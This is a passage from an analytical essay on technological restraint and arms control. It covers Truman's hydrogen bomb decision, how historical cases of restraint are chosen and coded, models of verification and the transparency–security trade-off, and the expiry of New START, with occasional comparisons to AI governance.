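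McMahon thought this was inconsistent. He asked Truman why the Super should be singled out for objection if atomic bombs could do the same job. He calculated that it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy, but acknowledged that few targets were that large. Moscow, for example, covered about 120 square miles. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, estimated that thirty atomic bombs would do as well as a Super against any realistic target, and that each Super would use up the materials for eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he thought the Super was only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

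Fermi and Rabi's proposal resembles the assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it can trust the other, so verification was crucial. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the commissioners told Truman they believed the United States could detect a first Soviet test. McMahon doubted that distant instruments would identify a fusion explosion, and he saw little use in learning of a test once the Soviets were ahead. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

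Even so, some people on opposite sides held fairly similar positions. Strauss and another commissioner, Gordon Dean, proposed secretly approaching Moscow about international control, and building the bomb only if that failed or seemed hopeless. Truman did not try this before he decided.

Later evidence counts against Oppenheimer's lunchtime prediction. Andrei Sakharov, who had joined the Soviet work on fusion weapons in 1948, wrote in his *Memoirs* that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. There is more support for the argument that the United States could safely wait. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York concluded that the committee had been basically right.

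### Who decided, and why

On 9 November the commissioners advised Truman against the Super by three to two. He passed the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. He also barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. In January the heads of the armed forces told him that it would be "intolerable" for only the Soviets to have the weapon, and he thought their report made a lot of sense. Two of the three commissioners who had opposed the Super began to waver. On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal was reluctant, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting.

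Reasoned choice explains much of this. The military chiefs set out the weapon's uses, estimated its cost at $100–200 million and answered the moral objections. But Robert LeBaron, a senior Pentagon official, had admitted in November that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the weapon, so at least some of its supporters evidently wanted it before they had worked out what it was for.

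Routine explains how Truman presented the decision. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. LeBaron, too, could not see why people objected to speeding up an existing programme. But if routine alone had driven the decision, we would expect the slow work of 1947–49 to have continued. Allison allows for dramatic change after a major crisis, and the Soviet test was such a crisis.

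Bargaining explains some of the recommendation's details. Acheson wanted it to postpone any decision on producing the bombs, but he gave way when Johnson objected. The document containing the recommendation, which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes, raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge later decisions. The political scientist Warner Schilling subtitled *The H-Bomb Decision* (Schilling, 1961) "how to decide without actually choosing". The General Advisory Committee had already explained that nobody could find out whether a Super would work without building and testing one.

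Sagan was explaining why countries acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States already had, but all three of his motives appear here. The Soviet test threatened security. It also created political danger at home, where opponents were attacking Acheson for "losing" China and Johnson said that every hour counted because of pressure from Congress. Moral norms persuaded most of the advisers but not the president. Security and domestic politics are almost impossible to separate here because the test alarmed both generals and voters. In a poll at the time, 73% favoured building the bomb and 18% opposed it, though about half of respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

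Collingridge's dilemma hardly applies here, because the advisers described the harm before anyone had built the weapon, and stopping would have been easy with so little work under way. Restraint failed anyway, which is evidence that knowing the harm early and being able to stop easily aren't enough when a government fears a rival.

The theories of regulation fit less closely, since no agency was regulating an industry. The timing matches Baumgartner and Jones's account, with years of neglect followed by a shock and a congressional committee eager to act. The opponents had moral arguments but lacked the kind of ally Yandle describes, a powerful group that stood to profit if the country renounced the bomb.

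Truman also risked more blame for refusing to build the Super than for building it. If he had refused and the Soviets had built one, the public would have blamed him for leaving the country exposed, but if he went ahead and the Soviets followed, nobody could prove that they would otherwise have held back. Galison and Bernstein suggest that Acheson may have been unwilling to face attacks at home for leaving America weak. A president can sometimes resist this pressure, as Richard Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons in 1969, but in 1950 hardly anyone in Truman's government had much to fear from supporting the Super.

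## Choosing and classifying the historical cases

Truman's approval of the hydrogen bomb is a single case, and anyone who wanted a more hopeful lesson could cite Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. To find out how often restraint works, or what makes it work, a researcher has to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

### Two collections of cases

Maas surveys about 160 possible cases of delay, refusal and abandonment, and notes whether one party held back alone, several held back together, or outsiders forced the decision. He also scores how strong the restraint was and how well the case would carry over to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He describes these scores as subjective.

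Maas's examples in Verfassungsblog include decisions that had no obvious connection to danger. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Conflicts of interest among the state elite stopped French hovertrains. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas chose such cases because he wants to know everything that can stop a technology, even infighting and budget changes, since lawmakers might be able to use some of it.

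AI Impacts asks the narrower question of when concern about harm to other people can overcome a large incentive to build. Its researchers find candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. They then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the party gave up and why. By October 2023 they had investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. They had listed eleven more cases but not yet investigated them, including airships, fracking, genetically modified crops and the dietary rules found in most cultures. They keep a separate list of cases in which people neglected a technology for other reasons, such as the slow start of nuclear weapons research in the Second World War.

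Neither collection can show how common restraint is, because both leave out the technologies that went ahead. They can also mislead about causes. If scientists had protested before every refusal on a list, protest would look effective even if many other technologies had gone ahead despite protests. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases chosen regardless of outcome, and each time she reached different conclusions from the original study.

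Adding every technology in history would not help either. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers who study why something happens to compare it only with cases where it could have happened. A study of why people build things should therefore exclude perpetual-motion machines, which nobody could build. By the same reasoning, a technology that went ahead belongs in a study of restraint only if somebody could have stopped it.

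### Missing records and false cases

Some biases make restraint look rarer than it is. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of research on how technologies fall out of use, describes an "innovation bias" that leads scholars to study the rise of technologies and neglect their fall. Chappidi and Singh found a similar problem with AI. Fewer than 5% of the 2,109 entries in their incident database involved an abandoned system. In a survey of practitioners, they collected 12 cases of abandoned projects and 23 of projects that people thought justified.

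Other biases make restraint look more common. Many unbuilt technologies would never have worked, would have lost money, or had a better rival. Some announced endings are only partial or temporary. Chappidi and Singh found 143 database entries with words such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" in the developer's response, but discarded 52 of them, some because the developer had only altered the system or later brought it back. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

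An invented example shows how much these problems matter. Suppose a historian lists 100 proposed technologies, of which 40 went ahead and 60 did not. The historian then finds that 25 of the 60 could never have worked. Another 25 of the 100 would have worked but offered nobody a worthwhile gain. Twenty of these were never built, and five went ahead, perhaps because an existing programme carried on.

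| Cases counted | Went ahead | Did not | Apparent rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Without the unworkable ones | 40 | 35 | 47% |
| Without the unworkable or untempting ones | 35 | 15 | 30% |

The historian has to look for untempting cases among the technologies that went ahead as well as among those that didn't. Checking only the unbuilt ones would give a restraint rate of 27%. If just five of the last fifteen parties held back for the sake of other people, the rate by AI Impacts' rule is 10%. If half of all genuine refusals left no record, there were 30 of them, and the rate rises to 46%. An honest historian could get anything from 10% to 60% from the same list, so a percentage means very little without the rule used to calculate it.

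### The dispute over early electric cars

In 1900 petrol cars made up about a fifth of American production, and electric and steam cars made up the rest. Ten years later petrol cars dominated. Maas classifies this as a case of delay and attributes it to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, found this very hard to believe. He pointed out that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and he thought the argument from hand cranks to femininity to lost sales had too many steps and too weak an effect. IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025) gives a more conventional account, in which touring mattered, but so did Ford's cheap mass production and the self-starter, which meant drivers of petrol cars no longer had to crank the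 engine by hand.

The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen offer another explanation in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (2021). They analysed more than 36,000 car models and concluded that the electricity grid had spread too slowly. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they explain that electric cars of the 1910s could travel about 90 miles on a charge and were not expensive for their performance. But makers could sell them only in cities, where there was electricity, and by the time the grid reached other places the industry had committed to petrol.

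In Taalbi and Nielsen's simulations, a grid that arrived 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in large cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts their possible market share at 68–79% in the 20-year case. The simulations are evidence against Dafoe's suspicion that early investment would not have saved the electric car, but they are not conclusive, because they have to assume that car makers would have responded to an earlier grid much as they did to the real one.

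Taalbi later checked the claim about masculinity against old advertisements. He reports in *Electric cars were once marketed as ‘women’s cars’* that makers aimed only 22% of electric cars at women between 1900 and 1904, but 77% in the 1910s. They turned to women after petrol cars had begun to win, so the feminine image can't have started the decline. Companies that advertised to women even survived longer. Taalbi thinks the image made a recovery harder later, when falling electricity prices had made electric cars cheaper to run. So Maas's explanation is partly right, but probably not for the period he had in mind.

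Whichever explanation is right, the case is weak evidence on whether a society can refuse a dangerous technology. Nobody gave up electric cars to prevent a disaster. Manufacturers that could have built them chose petrol because petrol cars sold better. The case is useful evidence against the idea that the best technology always wins, and Maas's collection needs a way to separate that question from restraint.

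### A coding sheet

One way to classify the cases is to answer the same questions about each one before deciding whether it counts as restraint. The table shows the answers for the early electric car and for guns in Tokugawa Japan.

| Question | Guns in Japan | Electric cars in America |
|---|---|---|
| Was it feasible at the time? | Yes, gunsmiths already made them | Yes, they were on sale by 1900 |
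| Who stood to gain from it? | Any lord who wanted a stronger army | Car makers and city drivers |
| Who decided? | The shogun's government | Makers and buyers, all separately |
| What were the stated and probable motives? | Probably to keep rivals at home weak, whatever officials said | Convenience and profit on both counts |
| Did the decision have legal force? | Yes, the government controlled the gunsmiths | No |
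| Did people comply? | Mostly, though some still made matchlocks | There was no rule to obey |
| How long did it last? | Roughly two centuries | Most of a century |
| What ended it? | The threat from American warships | Better batteries and concern about the climate |

Japan's refusal counts as restraint on a broad definition. It fails AI Impacts' stricter test if the shoguns were mainly protecting their own power.

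Each case needs two entries for feasibility, one for what people believed at the time and one for what turned out to be true. A government shows restraint when it refuses a weapon it believes will work, even if that belief is wrong, but not when it turns down a workable weapon because its advisers think the physics is wrong.

Motives are the easiest entry to get wrong. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation. When Stanford abandoned it, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh. Researchers could record this as a decision about money or about ethics, depending on whether they relied on the spokesperson or the critics. It is better to record both explanations, along with the timing. If the costs had been just as high for months before the criticism began, cost alone would be a poor explanation.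 Governments may instead be tempted to present the cancellation of a useless weapon as a matter of principle.

### Value to society and value to the builder

It can be hard to say who stood to gain from a technology, because it may be worth a great deal to society but very little to anyone able to build it. Suppose a technology would bring the public £100 billion in benefits and cost £3 billion to develop. If the developer can charge for only 2% of the benefits, it earns £2 billion and loses £1 billion overall, so it will drop the project without showing any restraint. If it could charge for 10%, refusing to build would mean giving up a profit of £7 billion.

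The value at stake in AI Impacts' three cases ran to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but nobody knows how much of it any one party could have captured. A company that gets a vaccine approved two months sooner, for example, may save many lives without selling many more doses. The real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. AI Impacts calls this problem "the biggest reason for doubt" about whether the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

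The doubt is weaker when a government decides. Health agencies exist partly to benefit the public, and governments already pay for public benefits when they subsidise solar panels or obesity research. A health ministry that turns down a life-saving technology is therefore giving up something it officially wants, even if the technology would never have made money.

A study of restraint should include dangerous new weapons because their value to the states that own them makes them tempting to build, but a ranking of technologies by their value to society would also put them near the bottom. The sheet should therefore record what the deciding party itself expected to gain, minus what it expected to give up.

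### Restraint that has lasted so far

If a ban has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving for 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. By year 35, it is more likely than not to have collapsed. For a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.2%.

Even a low yearly risk of failure can end a ban in the long run, and a long record can't prove that the risk is low. Fifty years without a failure is good evidence against a yearly risk of 6%, because a ban with that risk would last 50 years less than 5% of the time. It is only weak evidence against a risk of 2%, because a ban with that risk would last 50 years more than a third of the time.

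If a ban has held for 30 years and is still in force, a researcher knows only the minimum time it will last. It should be counted neither as a permanent success nor as a ban that ended after 30 years. Suppose two bans collapsed after 10 and 20 years, and two others still hold after 30 and 40. The collapsed bans lasted 15 years on average, and all four have lasted 25 years on average so far, but both figures underestimate how long such bans last. The better method is to divide the number of collapses by the total years the bans have been in force. Two collapses in 100 years give a yearly risk of 2%, which implies an average life of 50 years.

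That calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but it may fall as people get used to a ban, or rise as the technology becomes cheaper and more people learn to make it. The last row of the coding sheet, which records why earlier bans ended, is the best guide to what might end the surviving ones.

### When a past case applies to a new technology

Whether a historical case applies to a new technology depends on more than how similar the two technologies look. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, changes quickly, is built by private companies and would be hard for inspectors to monitor, and that governments don't agree on the danger. Hatz replies that a poor match can still be instructive if it shows why a successful nuclear policy would fail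 for AI. She is right, but that lesson is a warning about what could fail, and a prediction that restraint will succeed requires the conditions behind the earlier success to be present again.

The number of possible builders is one of those conditions, since persuading two governments is much easier than persuading a thousand laboratories. Another is visibility. AI Impacts observes that people soon notice a nuclear power station under construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. But governments can change how visible a technology is. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that they gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let other countries check. A technology that is hard to see today might be much easier to see after a decade of such policies, or harder if governments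 do nothing.

Substitutes and early profits affect how much builders must give up. If a state abandoned a weapon because another one did the same job, we can learn little from its decision about a technology with no substitute. Early profits create defenders of a technology and fund further work on it. AI Impacts is unsure how far limits on use would slow the development of dangerous AI, because developers might be able to make such systems more capable without releasing them widely.

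Favourable conditions don't guarantee restraint. In 1950 the hydrogen bomb had two likely builders, no commercial market and a partial substitute in the atomic bomb, but Truman still approved it. A failure of restraint in such conditions is more discouraging than one where hundreds of firms were already making money from the technology. Success is likewise more encouraging when conditions are unfavourable.

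A case also transfers badly if a few violations were tolerable with the old technology but wouldn't be with the new one. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built, so two power stations produce about twice as much nuclear waste as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Suppose twenty groups try to break a ban, and inspectors have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, one group gets through. If the harm is proportional to the number of successful groups, the ban has prevented 95% of it. But if one success is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring that down to 5%, the inspectors would need a 99.7% chance of stopping each group.

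## Judging arms control agreements between rivals

Governments that distrust each other sometimes agree to limit their weapons. In 1961 the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it happens and less expensive to prepare for. Egel and Vaynman add in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that a government needs to believe its rival sees some benefit in a deal, but not that the rival is trustworthy.

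Arms control agreements between rivals are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Their rarity is odd, because two rivals who arm equally fast end up poorer and no stronger relative to each other.

Rivals rarely agree to arms control, and the usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) object that a state can prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors in, and they use a model to explain why states so often refuse.

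### The model

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something such as territory or influence. In each period, A either makes B an offer or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can then spend money on arming in secret. If the attempt succeeds, it becomes public at once, because B wants to use its new strength to demand more. If it fails, it stays secret unless A detects it.

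Without a deal, B arms and keeps monitors out. A expects this, so B's secrecy protects only information beyond the fact that it is arming, such as details that would help A in a conflict.

Under a deal, B stops arming and A rewards it with better offers, which end if A catches B cheating. A deal without inspections, where A relies on its own spies and satellites, is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

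The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that failed.
- S is what the two states together save by making a deal instead of arming or fighting.
- k is what an attempt costs B.
- W is what B can expect once it has the new weapons.
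- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The left side is the loss B risks by cheating, and the right side is its gain. B loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows that it cheated, or if the attempt fails and A notices. The reward can't be larger than S, because if it were, A would do better without a deal.

Suppose that δ = 0.95, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 4. If λ is 0.1, B gains −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.33, from cheating. The reward is worth 0.95 to B, so to deter B, the chance of losing it must be at least 0.33/0.95, or about 35%. The chance that the attempt succeeds provides 10 percentage points of this, and A has to detect about 28% of failed attempts to provide the rest. If λ is 0.2 instead, the gain from cheating rises to 0.71 and the necessary detection chance to about 68%.

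A therefore has to watch B much more closely if B can arm quickly. But if a deal would save twice as much (S = 2), the required chance of detection at λ = 0.2 falls from 68% to 22%, so expensive races are easier to stop.

If λ were above about 26%, even certain detection would not deter B in this example, because B might finish arming before A could respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude these cases by assuming that each period is short enough for A to react in time.

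### What inspectors might learn

When A's own intelligence is too weak to deter cheating, inspections can raise the chance of detecting it. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum monitoring that deters cheating the transparency requirement. But inspectors who visit a base to look for one weapon may also learn how to attack the base. If they learn enough, A will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that monitoring must stay below the level at which this happens.

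Suppose inspections able to catch more than half of B's attempts would reveal enough to tempt A to attack. At λ = 0.1, the two states could settle on a detection chance between 28% and 50%. At λ = 0.2, they could not agree, because A would need at least 68%.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of cheating as soon as it happened and could respond as it would have without a deal. A would risk nothing by trying, and both sides would avoid the cost of a race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both states can arm and inspect each other. In that version, a severe transparency–security trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

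The model makes three predictions, which Coe and Vaynman test on these cases:

| Is A's own intelligence good enough? | Would adequate inspections reveal too much? | Prediction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | They aren't needed | A deal without inspections | Naval treaties between the world wars, SALT I |
| No | No | A deal with inspections | Second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles |
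| No | Yes | No deal | Iraq, land and air forces between the wars, the 1964 Freeze, first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles |

### Iraq and the interwar treaties

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for good. Iraq had come close to a nuclear bomb and still had the experts to try again. It had also hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very close inspections could have reassured the Americans, but the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam himself. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

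American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Iraq had a reason besides the trade-off to avoid permanent inspections, because it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far when they conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's palaces or to sites linked with the security office, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than the tapes, because a state with weapons to hide might have blocked the same visits.

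The interwar period allows a comparison of different weapons in the hands of the same powers. The Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties limited large warships without inspections and held back the naval race until the mid-1930s. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one.

The same governments failed to agree on armies or air forces. Factories could switch from civil aircraft to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to be inspected because inspections would have revealed how far its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it. The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

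This comparison is the strongest because the countries and the period stay the same while the weapons change. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another possible explanation, that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. The governments never agreed on which weapons were offensive.

### Missiles, satellites and a sensor at the factory gate

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that their own country could accept them either. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse. A government's public offer to accept inspections is therefore weak evidence that it would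 allow them.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers. The negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines, which were visible to satellites.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a different explanation. American satellites had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but the Soviets used the same rockets and launch facilities for space flights and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind. Several things had changed by 1972, and these two cases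 can't show which mattered most. In both explanations, though, a deal became possible when each side could check the other without inspections.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a better test of what inspections reveal. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviets refused. American officials later realised the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because even a cereal factory would have been open to inspection.

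A narrower problem was that one Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray device to measure the second stage at the factory exit without opening the missile's container. The United States accepted that the Soviets might still hide some violations.

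Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections. In a 1986 meeting, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders concluded that this would embarrass the army but hardly affect the balance of power. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

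The X-ray device is a clear example of technology easing the trade-off. The Soviet change is harder to interpret, because the leaders' opinion of the facts about the army changed while the facts stayed the same. If researchers infer how severe a trade-off was from whether the two sides agreed, no case can contradict the theory. Coe and Vaynman mostly avoid this problem by citing internal documents written during the negotiations.

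The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety and examined only some of the Cold War negotiations closely.

### Dual use and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why governments limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe consider whether an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If both use it everywhere, inspectors will see a great deal besides the banned weapon.

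| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for a deal (long-range missiles after 1970) | Deals with few or no inspections (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Deals with close inspection of a narrow activity (nuclear fuel) | A "dead zone" where deals usually fail (anti-satellite weapons) |

They classified 24 technologies this way, some of which moved between groups over time. Satellites had few uses in the early 1960s, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. A decade later, both armies relied on them, companies were starting to use them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, while the Reagan administration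 said that the inspections needed to verify a ban could reveal too much. The last attempt overlapped with the signing of the INF Treaty, so hostility between the two governments can't fully explain the failure.

Chemical weapons are a demanding test of this scheme. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans them completely, although much of the economy depends on the chemical industry. Both superpowers hesitated over inspections. Until the mid-1980s, Soviet negotiators wanted inspections to be voluntary. In 1984 the US Defense Secretary's office supported unrestricted access to all military and government sites, but the intelligence agencies, the military chiefs and the State Department did not want to propose something the United States couldn't accept itself. Chemical companies later pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

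Vaynman and Volpe treat the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence for their theory. They classify chemical technology as having few uses because only specialised military units handle the weapons, and they argue that governments worry more about military secrets than commercial ones. But they describe biological weapons in much the same terms and still place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone, where the Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification. If they had classified chemistry by its civilian uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention would have contradicted their prediction. The chemical convention is therefore weaker support for their theory than it first appears, and it suggests that negotiators can sometimes protect an industry's secrets well enough to reach a deal.

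Syria under Bashar al-Assad later violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Egel and Vaynman point out that this did not lead many other countries to use chemical weapons. A ban can evidently survive a serious violation that its inspections failed to prevent.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone and suggest that governments might do better to regulate how states use it than whether they have it.

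### When a rival becomes less predictable

Technology changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why a deal fails one year and succeeds a few years later. In her 2026 book, Vaynman attributes much of this variation to political volatility, such as a change of leader or public unrest. She argues that volatility can make cooperation easier, contrary to what most people would expect, because it makes governments less certain about what their rivals will do.

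Suppose a government gains 4 points from a deal if its rival complies and loses 8 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1, but they always take away another point by exposing secrets. If the rival has a 10% chance of complying, the government expects to lose 1.5 points from a deal with inspections and 6.8 from one without. If a new leader raises that chance to 50%, the government expects to gain half a point with inspections but still lose 2 without them. It can now take a chance on an agreement with inspections, even though it has no idea whether the new leader is honest. Vaynman calls this route "risking".

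The other route, "hedging", begins with governments that trust each other enough to rely on an informal understanding. When they become less sure of each other, they write it down and add light checks, such as exchanging reports.

The INF Treaty is one of Vaynman's examples. American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks this gave Moscow reason to wonder whether American policy might change, but this is partly a guess, since few precise accounts survive.

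Her theory addresses why governments make agreements but not why they keep them. Political changes in Germany and Japan ended the interwar naval limits. New leaders also take power far more often than governments sign arms control agreements, so most political upheavals must pass without producing an agreement.

### The case against arms control

Some analysts think even successful negotiations are usually a mistake. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control must fail between hostile states, because the hostility that makes it necessary also prevents it from working. Dodge takes up his argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) and maintains that democracies keep their promises while authoritarian rivals cheat when it suits them. By her account, Germany and Japan exceeded their naval limits and suffered few consequences, and the Soviet Union greatly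 expanded its nuclear forces after the 1972 agreements. She also says that a government that has celebrated a treaty has a political reason to play down violations.

Egel and Vaynman reply that cheating doesn't always ruin later agreements. The Soviet Union broke limits on missile defence by building a large radar station at Krasnoyarsk, and the United States still concluded the INF Treaty with it before they settled that dispute. But Russia later violated the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew from it.

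Gray also considered arms control either impossible or unimportant. This claim is hard to test, because anyone who holds it can dismiss a successful agreement as unimportant. The INF Treaty is a difficult case for his view, since the rivals were still hostile when they began negotiating and the treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles.

Dodge's point about punishment is more serious for Coe and Vaynman, whose model assumes that detected cheating ends the deal. If A responds to only half of the failed attempts it detects, the necessary detection chance in the earlier example doubles from 28% to 55% when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.2, it rises above 100%, so no inspections could make the deal work. The critics' evidence therefore shows that better inspections are of little use to a government that won't act on the results, but it doesn't refute the model.

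*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments may negotiate to disarm, to limit weapons that encourage a first strike, or to gain an advantage over a rival. Britain and the United States, for example, sought an advantage when they held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength. Rivals can also limit one weapon by treaty while they go on competing with others, so the number of treaties is a poor measure of restraint.

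### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had been in force since 2011, and the two governments had extended it once, in 2021. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

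Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, when its invasion of Ukraine had badly damaged relations, but both sides said they were still observing the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump gave no formal reply, according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*.

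Trump said Russia was violating the treaty and that he wanted a better one. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, also objected that the treaty did not cover China's growing forces or Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China, which had an estimated 600 warheads, said it would be unfair to expect it to join talks while its forces were so much smaller.

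In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the American position, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). In August, Dodge advised the United States not to rush into another agreement.

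Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to another Sputnik article, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026). They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but that statement doesn't limit any weapons.

The transparency–security trade-off explains only part of this. Satellites can count silos but can't see how many warheads a missile carries. According to NDTV, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned that without verification each country might load hundreds more warheads onto its missiles for fear that the other was doing so. But both governments had accepted inspections for years, and the main American objection was about China, which a two-state model leaves out. If China keeps building, the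 United States saves less by limiting its forces in a deal with Russia alone. In the earlier example with λ at 0.1, halving the savings raises the required chance of detection from 28% to 66%.

### What plain race models leave out

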